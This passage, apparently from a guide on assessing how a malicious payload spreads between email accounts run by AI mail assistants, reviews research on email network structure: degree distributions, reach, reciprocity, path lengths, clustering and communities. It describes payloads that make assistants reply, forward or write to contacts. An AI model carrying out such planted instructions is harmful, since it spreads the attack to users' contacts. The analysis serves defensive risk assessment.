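The largest gap between the data and the fitted curve is at degree 38. Two of the ten accounts, or 20%, have degree 38 or more, while the curve predicts (37.5/9.5)^(−1.42), or 14%. Ten random draws from the curve usually produce a much larger gap, so the power law would easily pass the resampling test.

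The best-fitting exponential for the same ten accounts has a scale of 14.7 and a log-likelihood of −36.9, compared with −36.1 for the power law. The power law fits slightly better, but the p-value for the difference is about 0.55, so the data give little reason to prefer either curve.

The two curves nevertheless differ greatly for larger hubs. Among accounts with degree 10 or more, one in 50 has a degree of at least 150 under the power law, compared with about one in 14,000 under the exponential. Clauset and colleagues likewise point out, for earthquakes and meteor impacts, that two curves can be indistinguishable over the observed range but differ enormously beyond it.

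### What the email studies reported

The table below includes two studies whose data need some explanation. Sims, Sinitsyn and Eidenbenz (*Hierarchical and Matrix Structures in a Large Organizational Email Network*, 2014) analysed two weeks of internal mail at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, covering about 32,000 addresses. Hossain, Wigand and Uddin (*Statistical Network Topology for Crisis Informetrics*, 2015) studied 131 days of Enron mail from 2001 and built a separate network for each day.

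| Graph | Link rule | Quantity | Reported form | Fitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel, all addresses | Any message, either direction | Degree | Power law, 1.81, with cutoff | Ebel and colleagues |
| Kiel, students only | Any message, either direction | Degree | Power law, 1.32 | Ebel and colleagues |
| Kiel, all addresses | Any message, sender to recipient | In-degree | Power law, 1.49 | Ebel and colleagues |
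| Kiel, all addresses | Any message, sender to recipient | Out-degree | Power law, 2.03 | Ebel and colleagues |
| Kiel, students only | Any message, sender to recipient | Out-degree | Broad, but not a power law | Ebel and colleagues |
| University address books | Owner to stored internal user | In-degree | Exponential, scale 8.57 | Newman and colleagues |
| University address books | Owner to stored internal user | Out-degree | Stretched exponential, scale 4.18 | Newman and colleagues |
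| URV | Messages both ways, at most 50 recipients | Degree | Exponential, scale 9.2 | Guimerà and colleagues |
| HP Labs | At least 30 messages, 5 each way, at most 10 recipients | Degree | Power law, 3.15 | Tyler and colleagues |
| Swedish backbone, all mail | Any message, including rejected ones | Degree | Not a power law | Moradi and colleagues |
| Swedish backbone, legitimate mail | Any legitimate message | Degree | Power law, 2.4 | Moradi and colleagues |
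| Los Alamos | Any internal message, sender to recipient | Out-degree above 40 | Power law, 2.47 | Sims and colleagues |
| Enron, daily | Messages sent that day | Messages sent | Power law, no exponent given | Hossain and colleagues |

All the power laws in the table come from log-log plots, so the exponents are rough descriptions and may be too low. The Kiel figures are the most doubtful. A pure power law with an exponent of 2 or less has an infinite average, so exponents such as 1.32 and 1.81 can hold only up to a cutoff. Ebel and colleagues do not describe how they fitted their lines. If they used a histogram, their results could have been affected by the same bias that gave an estimate of 1.5 for a true exponent of 2.5 in the test with artificial data.

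The boundary effect explains some of the variation within the Kiel log, because many low-degree outside addresses make the curve for all addresses steeper than the curve for students. The students' out-degrees do not follow a power law. Ebel and colleagues suggest that the sample may be too small or that students may have sent some mail from other accounts.

Hayashi, Minoura and Matsukubo, in *Recoverable prevalence in growing scale-free networks and the effective immunization*, refitted the Kiel logs with a different formula. Their out-degree exponent, 2.02, was almost the same as Ebel and colleagues', but their in-degree exponent was 1.82, compared with Ebel and colleagues' 1.49 ± 0.18. Among the graphs they fitted, the one restricted to mail between internal accounts had the in-degree distribution closest to an exponential. The address-book graph also has only internal links, and its in-degree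 distribution is exponential. Hayashi and colleagues don't settle on a reason, but they mention the possibility that links from outside help create the hubs. If so, a graph of internal mail would understate the number of accounts that receive mail from a great many people.

In the Swedish data, only the legitimate mail had a degree distribution that looked like a power law. The distributions for the week's full traffic and for the delivered spam alone both bent away from a straight line. Moradi and colleagues attribute the difference to machines that send spam automatically to huge numbers of addresses, which also explains why out-degree deviated more than in-degree. The full traffic's degree distribution moved closer to a power law as the days accumulated, while the in-degree and out-degree distributions of legitimate mail were much the same after four days as after seven.

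The exponential at URV has a scale of 9.2, so the largest degree among the 1,133 users should be around 9.2 × ln 1,133 ≈ 65. The recorded maximum, given in the last section, is 71, so the filtered graph does seem to lack a heavy tail. Tyler and colleagues reported a power law at HP Labs, although they also used a two-way rule and a recipient limit. With only 367 people, most of them outside the tail, their graph is probably too small to distinguish a power law from a log-normal or even an exponential.

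Unlike the other studies, Hossain and colleagues define degree in the Enron network as the number of messages sent, so someone who wrote 50 times to one colleague would score 50. They take straight lines on log-log plots and the dominance of a few people as signs of a power law. The ten most active of 151 people sent about 60% of the messages. An exponential distribution would give them only about 25%, so the inequality is large. But a log-normal with a wide enough spread would also give 60%, so this figure cannot distinguish a log-normal from a power law.

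### The address books tested again

Clauset and colleagues applied the full procedure to one email data set, the sizes of the university's 4,581 address books. It was among 24 data sets they tested that people had suspected of following power laws. The largest address book had 333 entries.

The best lower bound for the power law was 57 ± 21 entries, and the exponent above it was 3.5 ± 0.6. Only 196 users had address books that large, which is 4.3% of the address books and 1.2% of everyone in the network. That count is very uncertain, with an estimated error of 449, because a slightly lower bound would include many more users.

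The power law passed the resampling test with a p-value of 0.16, not far above the limit of 0.1. The comparisons with other curves were mostly inconclusive:

| Alternative | Better fit | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Power law | 0.52 | Undecided |
| Log-normal | Log-normal | 0.27 | Undecided |
| Stretched exponential | Stretched exponential | 0.26 | Undecided |
| Power law with cutoff | Power law with cutoff | 0.05 | Cutoff favoured |
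| Poisson | Power law | below 0.01 | Poisson ruled out |

The only alternative the test could rule out was the Poisson distribution, which randomly placed links would produce. Clauset and colleagues concluded that the data support a power law only if it has a cutoff.

This is consistent with the stretched exponential that Newman and colleagues fitted in 2002. Their curve describes address books of all sizes, while the later test covers only the largest 4% and could not distinguish a stretched exponential from a power law in that range. A system with more than 16,000 users was too small to settle the question, and few companies that deploy a mail assistant will have a larger one.

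### The dispute over scale-free networks

The disagreement about email is part of a much wider one. Holme (2019) recounts in *Rare and everywhere* that Barabási and Albert reported power laws in three quite different networks in 1999 and proposed a common explanation. Many researchers then found power laws in networks of all kinds, often from log-log plots.

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied the stricter tests to nearly 1,000 networks. They found that strongly scale-free structure is rare and that a log-normal fits most networks as well as a power law or better. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free. In the preprint (Broido and Clauset, 2018), 4% of 927 data sets met the strictest definition of scale-free structure and 52% met the weakest.

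A single data set can produce several graphs, such as one for in-degree and one for out-degree, so each definition in the preprint sets a share of graphs that must pass. The main ones are cumulative:

- Weakest: in at least half of the graphs, the resampling test does not reject the power law.
- Weak: the tail also has at least 50 nodes.
- Strong: the exponent is also between 2 and 3, and in at least half of the graphs no alternative fits significantly better.
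- Strongest: at least 90% of the graphs meet these requirements, and no alternative fits better in at least 95%.

The address-book sizes would qualify as Weak, with a p-value of 0.16 and 196 users in the tail. They would not qualify as Strong, because the exponent is 3.5 and a power law with a cutoff fits better. In the table of email studies, only the exponents for Kiel out-degree, legitimate Swedish mail and Los Alamos lie between 2 and 3.

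Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, replied that this standard is unrealistic. Real networks grow through many noisy processes, which can hardly be expected to produce a perfect power law. Even preferential attachment, the best-known model of how scale-free networks arise, does not produce a pure one. They prefer a looser definition from statistics, in which the cumulative share is

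ℓ(*k*) × *k*^(−(α−1)),

where ℓ(*k*) is any function that varies slowly at high degrees. (Formally, ℓ(*tk*)/ℓ(*k*) approaches 1 as *k* grows, for any fixed *t* above zero. A constant and a logarithm both qualify.)

One study estimated the exponent in three ways and classified a network's degree distribution as a power law if all three estimates were below 5. Of 115 networks with more than 1,000 nodes each, 49% of the undirected ones qualified. Among the directed networks, 24% qualified for both in-degree and out-degree, and 82% for at least one. The address books, with an exponent of 3.5, would probably qualify.

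Much of the dispute is therefore about definitions, and Holme argues that adjusting the terminology would make the subject less controversial. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* supports Voitalov and colleagues on different grounds. It compares small samples of a network's nodes with the whole network and finds that, in many cases, limited size alone could account for departures from a power law.

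The looser definition has a serious drawback for someone assessing a mail system, because it concerns only what happens as degrees grow without limit and allows any shape below any chosen degree. Voitalov and colleagues accept that no finite set of data can test it, that their limit of 5 is arbitrary, and that the behaviour of a finite network may depend on ℓ(*k*). In a company with 5,000 accounts, no account can have more than 4,999 internal contacts, so the behaviour at unlimited degrees is irrelevant. The stricter tests are more useful here because they concern degrees that exist. A network that fails them is not necessarily safe, however, since a log-normal can also have very large hubs.

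### Where the tail comes from

Knowing why some accounts have so many contacts helps the assessor judge whether the same hubs will appear in another organisation or in next year's log. Researchers have offered three main explanations.

The best-known explanation for a power law is **preferential attachment**, in which nodes gain new links in proportion to the number they already have. Ebel and colleagues tested a version of it on the Kiel out-degrees, in which the exponent should be 1 + 1/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the number of new nodes per new link. They estimated *a* as 0.597, which gives an exponent of 3.48, far from the measured 2.03. A model in which people link to their contacts' contacts also failed, because it gave too much clustering and no power law. Ebel and colleagues suspect a combination of the two models would work.

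Newman and colleagues propose a weaker form of preferential attachment for address books, in which people with large books add new entries more often than others, but less than in proportion to the book's size. This produces a stretched exponential for out-degree. If people choose whom to add more or less at random, in-degree becomes exponential. The proposal accounts for both curves, but the data are a snapshot, so they do not show whether address books grow this way. Broido and Clauset caution that several mechanisms can produce the same degree distribution, which makes the distribution weak evidence for any one of them.

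Another explanation, from Guimerà and colleagues, is that active relationships take effort, which limits how many a person can maintain and cuts off the tail of the distribution. This fits their graph of two-way contacts well. They add that people can easily keep many electronic acquaintances, though most are probably inactive. A mail assistant may weaken the limit further by reducing the effort of writing and answering mail. Degree distributions from mail that people wrote themselves could then understate the degrees of accounts with assistants.

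Sims and colleagues explain the tail by announcements sent down a hierarchy. In their model, the head of an organisation writes to all *N* members and deals directly with *l* managers. Each of these managers writes to their own *N*/*l* people and deals with *l* managers at the next level, and so on down. Assistants also send announcements, so each post has *a* senders. At *x* levels below the top, (*al*)^*x* senders each reach *N*/*l*^*x* people. Each step down multiplies the number of senders by *al* and divides their reach by *l*, which gives a power law with exponent ln(*al*)/ln(*l*) without requiring the network to have grown over time.

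They measured a slope of 2.47 at Los Alamos for accounts with more than 40 recipients. Assuming that each manager deals with four others, they concluded that *a* is about 7, or six assistants per manager. That is probably too many, because the model counts the senders at each level, whereas the plot counts the accounts with each exact out-degree. Higher levels cover a proportionately wider range of out-degrees, so the slope on the plot should be steeper than the model's exponent by one. Subtracting one gives an exponent of 1.47 and an *a* of about 2, or one assistant per manager.

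The fitted line also looks reasonable in other ways on this reading. It implies a largest out-degree of roughly 10,000, close to the laboratory's number of employees, and about 30 accounts that each wrote to 1,000 or more addresses within the two weeks. The most likely hubs are therefore senior managers, their assistants and the service accounts that send notices to everyone.

The explanations based on the effort of maintaining links and on announcements can both be right, because they concern different messages. The power law at Los Alamos begins at 40 recipients, close to the limit of 50 at URV. Guimerà and colleagues therefore left out most of the kind of mail that Sims and colleagues set out to explain, so it is not surprising that they found an exponential rather than the power law found at Los Alamos.

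### Working from the measured degrees

The studies fitted different curves, but they all found that degrees vary much more than random linking would produce. Address books had an average of 12.45 entries and a standard deviation of 21.5, while random linking with the same average would give a standard deviation of about 3.5. Even the exponential distribution at URV has about three times the spread of a random graph with the same average. The exact form of the distribution is much less certain and depends on the type of record used and the rule that defines a link.

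An assessor usually does not need a fitted curve. Clauset and colleagues observe that network engineers may need only to quantify a heavy tail, without deciding whether it is a power law. The spreading threshold does not require a fitted curve either, because it depends on the averages of the degree and of its square, which can be calculated directly from the list of degrees.

These averages are sensitive to the largest accounts. The address book with 333 entries is one of 4,581 but contributes about 4% of the sum of the squared sizes. The assessor should check whether each of the largest accounts is a person, a shared mailbox or a mailing list, and repeat the calculation without any that a payload could not use.

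A fitted curve is needed only to predict degrees outside the record, for example after a merger or over a full year when the log covers a month. The assessor should then fit every form that the tests cannot rule out and report the range of predictions. For the firm with 200 accounts, this would mean fitting both the power law and the exponential, whose estimates for hubs of degree 150 or more differ by a factor of nearly 300.

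## Measuring direction, path lengths and reach

The degrees show how many accounts a payload could reach in one step. To count all the accounts it could eventually reach, the assessor must follow the links from account to account in the direction the payload would travel. This count is a worst case because it assumes every account passes the payload on to all its contacts.

### Finding the accounts within reach

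The usual method is **breadth-first search**. The first round lists every account that the starting account links to. Each later round adds any unlisted accounts that those from the previous round link to, and the search ends when a round adds none. The list is the starting account's reach, and the round in which an account first appears is its distance from the start.

In the small firm's address books, Ana reaches five people in the first round, then Gus in the second and Hana in the third. Ben also reaches everyone, but needs four rounds.

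Repeating the search from every account is slow in a large network and usually unnecessary, because most of the connected accounts fall into three sets. The **core** is the giant strongly connected component, in which every account can reach every other. **Upstream** accounts can reach the core, but the core cannot reach them. **Downstream** accounts are the opposite: the core can reach them, but they cannot reach the core. Two searches are enough to find all three:

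1. Choose an account that is probably in the core, such as one with many links in both directions.
2. Search forwards for every account it can reach.
3. Search backwards, against the direction of the links, for every account that can reach it.
4. Accounts on both lists form the core. Those only on the forward list are downstream, and those only on the backward list are upstream.

If very few accounts are on both lists, the starting account was outside the core and the assessor should try another. Standard graph software can also find every strongly connected component in a single run, which takes time proportional to the total number of nodes and links.

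In the small firm, starting with Fay gives a core of three accountants, with Ana and Ben upstream and nobody downstream. Carl, Dina and Eli belong to none of the three sets because they have no path to or from the core, though Ana can reach them. An outbreak infects three people if it starts in the core and all eight if it starts upstream.

### The university's address books

Newman and colleagues made the same calculation for their address-book graph. Of its 57,029 links, 13,176 had a matching link in the opposite direction, which is a reciprocity of 0.231. They calculated that random linking would give 0.00095. Two people who list each other can each infect the other, so they belong to the same strongly connected component.

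Other email records have similar reciprocity. Garlaschelli and Loffredo, in *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed networks*, corrected for the fact that dense networks have more two-way links by chance. Their measure is

ρ = (*r* − *a*)/(1 − *a*),

where *r* is the reciprocity and *a* is the share of all possible directed links that exist. It is 0.231 for the address books, where *a* is so small that the correction makes no visible difference, and 0.194 for the messages at Kiel. An artificial network built to match only the measured degrees would miss this feature. According to *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed, signed networks* (2024), random models of that kind do not reproduce the reciprocity of real networks.

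In-degree and out-degree in the address books also had a correlation of 0.53, so people with large address books tended to appear in many other people's. A payload is therefore more likely to reach an account that can send it to many others. The published figures imply that a link leads, on average, to a user with about 16 stored addresses, while the average user has 3.38. *Directedness of Information Flow in Mobile Phone Communication Networks* (Peruani and Tabourier, 2011) found that the spread of information through phone calls was extremely sensitive to the correlation between in-degree and out-degree.

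An average of 16 is far above the threshold for a giant core. According to *Giant strongly biconnected components of directed networks* (Yang, Laubenbacher and Min, 2026), a giant core appears in a randomly linked network once a link leads to an account with, on average, more than one outgoing link.

Newman and colleagues then assumed that a virus mailed itself to every stored address and infected every recipient. Any outbreak that reached the core infected between 9,108 and 9,132 users. That is 54% of the network, or 90% of the 10,110 users with at least one link.

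The sizes are so close because each of these outbreaks infects the whole core and everyone downstream of it, 9,108 users in total. The starting point affects the size only if it is upstream, because the outbreak then also infects that account and any others it can reach outside the core and downstream sets. Few accounts were upstream, so this added at most 24 users. The small firm's outbreaks varied much more, from three to eight, because five of its eight people were outside the core.

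Most of the downstream users had no address book. Only 4,581 users in the whole network had one, so at least 4,527 of the 9,108 victims, about half, could not have passed the virus on. For the same reason, at most 27% of users could have started a large outbreak. That limit offers little protection against an attacker, who can choose the first recipient. Mail assistants could also bring many of the users without address books into the core, since an assistant can reply to mail even from an account with no stored addresses.

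A core can depend on very few accounts. If Gus left the accountants' firm, Fay could no longer reach Hana. Yang and colleagues therefore also calculate the size of a sturdier set, in which every pair of accounts can still reach each other after any other single account is removed. For a random network with an average of two links in each direction, their formulas put 63% of accounts in the core but only 22% in the sturdier set. The size of the core alone does not show how well it would stay connected if some users turned their assistants off.

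### Path lengths

Reach says nothing about how many times a payload must copy itself to get from one account to another. The usual measure is the average length of the shortest path between two accounts. Ebel and colleagues compared three values for the Kiel network, ignoring the direction of messages:

| Network | Average shortest path |
|---|---|
| Kiel, as measured | 4.95 steps |
| Same degrees, links placed at random | 3.43 steps |
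| Random graph with the same average degree | 10.10 steps |

The last two rows differ because of the branching factor. With the Kiel degrees, an average account has about 3 contacts, and each further step multiplies the number of accounts reached by about 57. This gives roughly 160 accounts at two steps and 9,400 at three, and a fourth step would more than cover the network. In the random graph, each step multiplies the number by only about three, so covering the same network takes about ten steps.

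The measured paths are longer than the degrees alone would predict. Ebel and colleagues attribute this to local clusters, where people use many of their links and a message often returns to someone who already has it. The log also omits direct links between outside addresses, which probably lengthens the paths too.

Newman's review gives an average path length of 5.22 steps for the address-book graph, leaving out pairs with no path between them. That is the usual convention, but it can make a poorly connected network look compact. In the small firm, all 28 pairs have a path if direction is ignored, and the average is 1.96 steps. If paths must follow the direction of the address-book links, only 20 of the 56 ordered pairs have one, yet their average is lower, at 1.7 steps. Newman suggests the harmonic mean as a better measure. It is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal distance, with a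 missing path counted as zero in that average. This gives 1.6 steps without direction and 3.9 with it, correctly showing that the directed network is harder to cross.

A payload may not travel far even when paths are short. If each step succeeds half the time, a given five-step path delivers the payload about 3% of the time, although two accounts usually have more than one path between them.

### Reach in incomplete records

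Measures that follow direction are much more sensitive to missing mail than measures that ignore direction. The table shows the share of all addresses in the largest component when direction is ignored and the share in the largest strongly connected component.

| Graph | Ignoring direction | Strongly connected |
|---|---|---|
| European institution, all addresses | 84.8% | 12.9% |
| European institution, members only | 98.1% | 79.9% |
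| Swedish backbone, all mail | 81.1% | 0.68% |
| Swedish backbone, legitimate mail | 68.6% | 3.28% |

The first two rows come from the same institution. SNAP's *EU email communication network* has complete mail for only 1,258 of its addresses. Its largest strongly connected set contains 34,203 addresses, exactly the number that both sent and received mail in the data, so every other address only sent or only received. An outsider who received one announcement and never answered has no outgoing links in this graph because of the boundary effect.

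The members-only graph, SNAP's *email-Eu-core*, avoids this effect, and its strongly connected share rises to 79.9%. Missing mail probably explains only part of the difference, because colleagues also have more reason to write to each other than outsiders do.

The Swedish figures are more extreme. Moradi and colleagues found 4.9 million addresses in one component when they ignored direction, but the largest strongly connected set had only 41,593. They call both strongly connected components, so anyone quoting the 81% needs to check which graph it describes. Spam is part of the reason for the gap, since few people answer it, but restricting the graph to legitimate mail raises the strongly connected share only to 3.28%.

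Where the researchers collected the traffic probably explains much of the remaining gap. Because of routing policies, they saw less outgoing than incoming mail on the link, so they could record a message and miss the reply. The missing internal mail probably widens the gap. Their counts of directed and undirected links imply only 12,380 two-way pairs in all the week's traffic, a reciprocity of 0.002. If the legitimate mail had the same reciprocity as the Kiel messages, it alone would contain around 60,000 such pairs. Some of the shortfall must come from the collection period, since a week leaves less time for replies than the 112 days at Kiel.

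The data are not enough to determine exactly how much spam, missing traffic and the short window each contribute to the small core. Moradi and colleagues suggest that measurement shortcomings may explain its size, and note that studies of phone calls and the web found cores with about 28% of all nodes. An assessor should not treat 0.68% as an upper limit on a payload's reach.

The same gaps affect path lengths. In the legitimate Swedish mail, the average path length was 7.70 steps for the whole week but ranged from 5.33 to 13.69 on single days. The commonly used Enron graph treats every link as two-way, so it cannot show the effect of direction. SNAP therefore lists the same share of nodes, 91.8%, for its largest weakly connected and largest strongly connected components.

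### Directed or undirected links

Researchers disagree about whether direction matters for email viruses. Newman and colleagues treated the network as directed, because someone in your address book may not have you in theirs. Ebel and colleagues treated it as undirected, because a virus can also take addresses from stored messages, which leave the sender and recipient with each other's addresses. They made an exception for chain letters, in which the sender asks each recipient to forward the message to other people.

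Zou and colleagues modelled the network as undirected, though they accepted that it is, strictly speaking, directed. They reasoned that if Ana has Ben's address, she has probably written to him, so his computer probably holds hers. Given the reciprocity of 0.231, this would be a poor assumption for a virus that reads only address books. It is much more reasonable for one that searches the whole mailbox, unless the user has deleted the old mail.

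The choice therefore depends on where the virus looks for addresses. Balthrop and colleagues, a group that included all three authors of the address-book study, later took this position, with a directed graph for address-book viruses such as Love Letter and an undirected one for viruses such as Klez. The same approach works for payloads, although an assistant has more ways to choose recipients:

| What the payload makes the assistant do | Links it can use | Treatment |
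|---|---|---|
| Reply to other mail | From each recipient back to the sender | Directed, against the flow of mail |
| Write to stored contacts | From each user to the stored addresses | Directed |
| Forward to people the user writes to | From each sender to the recipients | Directed, with the flow of mail |
| Write to every address in the mailbox | Between everyone who has exchanged mail | Undirected |

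A payload that spreads by replying is the least like the older viruses. Replying to the message that carried it only returns it to an account that already has it, so it must reply to other people to spread. Suppose Dina, the supplier, sends Ana invoices and Ana never writes to her. A payload in Ana's account can reach Dina by replying to an invoice, but one in Dina's account can't reach Ana this way because it has no message from her to answer. Accounts that receive mail from many people, such as a help desk, could spread such a payload most widely.

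Reversing every link leaves the core unchanged but swaps the upstream and downstream sets. The assessor can therefore use one message graph for both replying and forwarding, as long as they calculate reach in the right direction for each. In the European institution's full graph, a forwarding payload that starts in the core can spread to addresses that only received mail, while a replying payload can spread to addresses that only sent mail. Many of these send-only addresses may be spam senders or automatic accounts that no assistant reads.

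The directed address-book graph of Newman and colleagues fits a payload that emails stored contacts. But if the mail program automatically saves the address of everyone the user writes to or hears from, most links will run both ways and an undirected graph will be a good approximation. Forwarding corresponds to Ebel and colleagues' exception for chain letters. The links show which contacts the assistant might choose, but it may forward a message to only one or two of those contacts, so the calculated reach is especially likely to be too high.

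Direction matters much less for mail within an organisation. In the members-only graph, a payload that starts in the core and always succeeds would reach 80% to 98% of the members, whether it spread by replying, by forwarding to people the user already writes to, or by writing to everyone in the mailbox.

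## Measuring clustering and finding communities

The worst-case reach counts every account a payload could get to, but many of the links the payload follows lead to people who already have it. Clustering measures how common such links are, and communities show where they are concentrated. Both measurements need to be compared with chance, because even randomly placed links form some triangles and leave some groups that look separate.

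### Clustering compared with chance

The Kiel network has a clustering coefficient of 0.156. Ebel and colleagues compared it with the two random networks they used for path lengths. If any two addresses are equally likely to be linked, the expected coefficient equals the probability of a link, 0.000048, and Kiel's is more than 3,000 times higher. If the links are random but every address keeps its measured degree, the coefficient could be as high as 0.0187, which would make Kiel's only about eight times higher.

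The two baselines differ because hubs create triangles by accident. Suppose that two people are both contacts of Ana. Each has on average *b* further links, where *b* is the branching factor. The network has *N*⟨*k*⟩ link ends in total, so any one of the first person's further links leads to the second with probability *b*/(*N*⟨*k*⟩). With *b* such links, the chance that the two are linked is about

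*C* = *b*²/(*N*⟨*k*⟩).

For Kiel, this is 57²/172,500 = 0.019. The branching factor is squared, so a few very large hubs can raise the expected clustering enormously.

The same-degree baseline is the right one for an assessor, who has already measured the degrees and wants to know what clustering adds to them. Newman and Park, in *Why social networks are different from other types of networks*, show that a coefficient can be misleading without it. A food web of 92 species has a seemingly high coefficient of 0.40, which is below the 0.47 expected from its degrees alone. The World Wide Web has a coefficient of 0.11, against an expected 0.048. By contrast, in all four social networks they examined, the measured value was at least ten times the expected one. One of the four was the address-book network, where Newman and colleagues had found 0.168 against an expected 0.017.

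Newman and Park also show that the baseline clustering coefficient depends on the tail of the degree distribution. In most networks it shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but with a power-law exponent below 7/3 it stays constant or rises. A clustering coefficient from a small network is therefore a poor guide to what is normal in a large one.

The next table adds a much denser network from *An Email Attachment is Worth a Thousand Words, or Is It?* (Tsipenyuk and Crowcroft, 2017), which analysed the mail between 150 core Enron employees. These employees had an average of 24 contacts within the group. The same-degree values for Enron and URV are approximate because they were calculated by applying the formula to the published averages and spreads of their degrees.

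| Graph | Measured clustering | Links equally likely | Same degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel | 0.156 | 0.00005 | 0.019 |
| University address books | 0.168 | 0.0004 | 0.017 |
| URV | 0.31 | 0.008 | about 0.03 |
| Enron, 150 employees | 0.545 | 0.16 | about 0.27 |
| Swedish backbone, all mail | 0.0017 | 0.0000003 | unknown |
| Swedish backbone, legitimate mail | 0.0100 | 0.000004 | unknown |

Enron has the highest clustering coefficient in the table, but it is only about twice what the network's degrees predict. Many triangles are unavoidable in a group where everyone writes to a sixth of the others.

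Ebel and colleagues averaged a score over all addresses, while Newman and Park counted triangles, so the similarity between 0.156 and 0.168 is partly a coincidence. The URV figure comes from Arenas, Danon and colleagues, in *Community analysis in social networks*. *Branching Dynamics of Viral Information Spreading* (2011) gives a clustering coefficient of 0.22 for a university email network in which a typical contact has 18.9 contacts. URV's degrees imply almost exactly the same number of contacts, so the two networks are probably the same. Both clustering values are far above the baseline.

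The Kiel clustering coefficient is probably too low because of the boundary effect. Every triangle in the graph must include at least two students, so emails between two outside friends of a student don't raise the coefficient.

### Legitimate mail and spam

The Swedish backbone has by far the lowest clustering. Moradi and colleagues still call it high, because 0.0017 is about 5,000 times the value for a random graph of the same size. They did not calculate a same-degree baseline, which might not support their conclusion. A branching factor of about 190 would be enough to produce 0.0017 by chance, by the formula above, and the full traffic includes machines that send spam to huge numbers of addresses. For the legitimate mail, a branching factor of about 106 would be enough.

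The low values probably reflect where the researchers collected the mail more than how people write to each other. If a cable carried only mail between one network and the rest of the world, every message would join an inside address to an outside one. A graph of such messages could not contain triangles, because at least two of any three addresses would be on the same side and so would not be linked. The triangles in the Swedish data must come from exceptions, such as mail passing through on its way elsewhere or people using an account from outside its home network. These data therefore do not show that email between organisations hardly clusters.

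The contrast between legitimate mail and spam is more reliable, since both came from the same cable. Over the week, legitimate mail had a clustering coefficient of 0.00995 and delivered spam 0.00119. Adding the rejected messages to the spam lowered its coefficient to 0.00093. On single days, legitimate mail was between 9 and 22 times as clustered as delivered spam. Spam is less clustered because spammers write to strangers, who mostly do not know each other.

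*Personal Email Networks* applies the same idea to a single user's mailbox. In its example, one connected set of addresses has a clustering coefficient of zero, and a smaller set has a coefficient of 0.67. The smaller set is very likely to be part of the user's social circle, so a filter can accept mail from it. Such a filter would do little against a malicious payload sent from a real contact's account.

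Unlike spam, mass mailings can raise the clustering coefficient if the graph links the recipients to each other. Tsipenyuk and Crowcroft built a second Enron network in which two employees are linked if they shared an attachment, so a single document sent to 193 people links all of them to each other. The coefficient was 0.716, and it fell to 0.566 when they ignored mailings to more than 35 people. Adding reply-to-all links to a graph should cause a similar increase.

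### Finding communities by removing links

Newman and Park suggest that social networks cluster because people belong to groups. In their model, each person belongs to one or more groups and knows each fellow member with a fixed probability. This is enough to produce high clustering. If the groups differ in size, people with many contacts also tend to know each other, because members of a large group all have many potential contacts. The model does not show which groups exist in a particular network, so finding them requires a community detection method.

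Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman proposed one of the best-known methods in 2002. It relies on the fact that messages between two communities have to cross one of the few links that join them. The number of shortest paths that use a link is its **betweenness**, and the method repeatedly removes the link with the highest value:

1. Find the shortest path between every pair of nodes and count how many paths use each link. If a pair has several equally short paths, share the count among them.
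2. Remove the link with the highest count.
3. Count again, because the removal changes many of the remaining paths.
4. Repeat until the network splits, and then continue within each piece.

In the network of eight addresses, the counts are:

| Links | Paths at the start | Paths after the first removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ana–Fay | 15 | removed |
| Ana–Dina, Ana–Eli | 7 each | 4 each |
| Ana–Ben, Ana–Carl | 6 each | 3 each |
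| Fay–Gus, Fay–Hana | 6 each | 1 each |
| Ben–Carl, Gus–Hana | 1 each | 1 each |

The link between Ana and Fay carries 15 paths, since each of the five people on Ana's side needs it to reach each of the three accountants. Removing it splits the network into the two communities visible by eye. If the method continues, it separates Dina and Eli from Ana's group one at a time and then breaks up the two triangles in an arbitrary order.

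The method therefore needs a rule for when to stop. Tyler and colleagues never split a piece with fewer than six people, because the smallest network with two real communities is two triangles joined by a link. For a larger piece of *n* people, they stop if no link carries more than *n* − 1 paths. A link to somebody with only one contact carries exactly that many, and cutting off one person does not reveal a community. In the small firm, the busiest link carries 15 paths, well above the threshold of 7, so the method removes it. This leaves pieces of five and three people, which are too small to split, so the process stops.

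A person who works equally closely with two groups is hard to place with any method that assigns everyone to exactly one. The result can depend on which of two similar links the method removes first. Tyler and colleagues made use of this variation by running the process 50 times, each time estimating the counts from a random selection of starting points, and recording how often each person landed in each community. In one community, five members appeared in all 50 runs, and three others appeared in 29, 15 and 7 runs. A message leaving the group would probably pass through one of those three.

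The method's main drawback is that it is slow, because it recounts the paths after every removal. The 50 runs took about two hours on a 2003 desktop computer for a network of only 367 people. The running time rises steeply with network size, so an organisation with tens of thousands of accounts needs a faster method.

### Modularity and block models

Most current software instead scores whole divisions of the network and searches for the best one. The usual score is **modularity**, the share of links that fall inside communities minus the share expected if the links were random but every node kept its degree. It therefore has the right baseline built in. For a network with *L* links, it is

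*Q* = Σ [ *L*ᶜ/*L* − (*D*ᶜ/2*L*)² ],

where the sum runs over communities, *L*ᶜ is the number of links inside a community and *D*ᶜ is the sum of its members' degrees. Ana's group has five of the nine links and a degree sum of 11, and the accountants have three links and a degree sum of 7. This gives

*Q* = 5/9 − (11/18)² + 3/9 − (7/18)² = 0.36.

Putting all eight people in one community would give a score of zero. A large network has too many possible divisions to try them all, so algorithms such as Leiden start with every node in its own community, move nodes between communities as long as the score rises, then merge each community into a single node and repeat the process.

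One well-known weakness of modularity is that even a purely random network can have a division with a high score, because there are so many possible divisions that some will cut few links by chance. The assessor should run the same program on random networks with the same degrees and compare the scores.

Modularity also overlooks small communities in large networks. Merging two communities joined by a single link raises the score whenever the product of their degree sums is less than 2*L*, where *L* is the number of links in the network. Take a company with 50,000 links and two teams of 15 people, in which all members of a team write to each other and only one link joins the teams. Each team has a degree sum of 211, and 211² is about 44,500, well below 100,000. A program that maximizes modularity would therefore report the two teams as one community of 30. Applying the program again inside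 each community helps. *Dynamic Silos* did this in modelling Microsoft's email, until no community had more than 250 accounts.

A **stochastic block model** assumes that each node belongs to a block and that the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on their blocks. Fitting the model means finding the blocks that make the observed links most probable. Blocks need not have many internal links, so the model can find groups that maximizing modularity would miss, such as help-desk accounts that write to everyone except each other.

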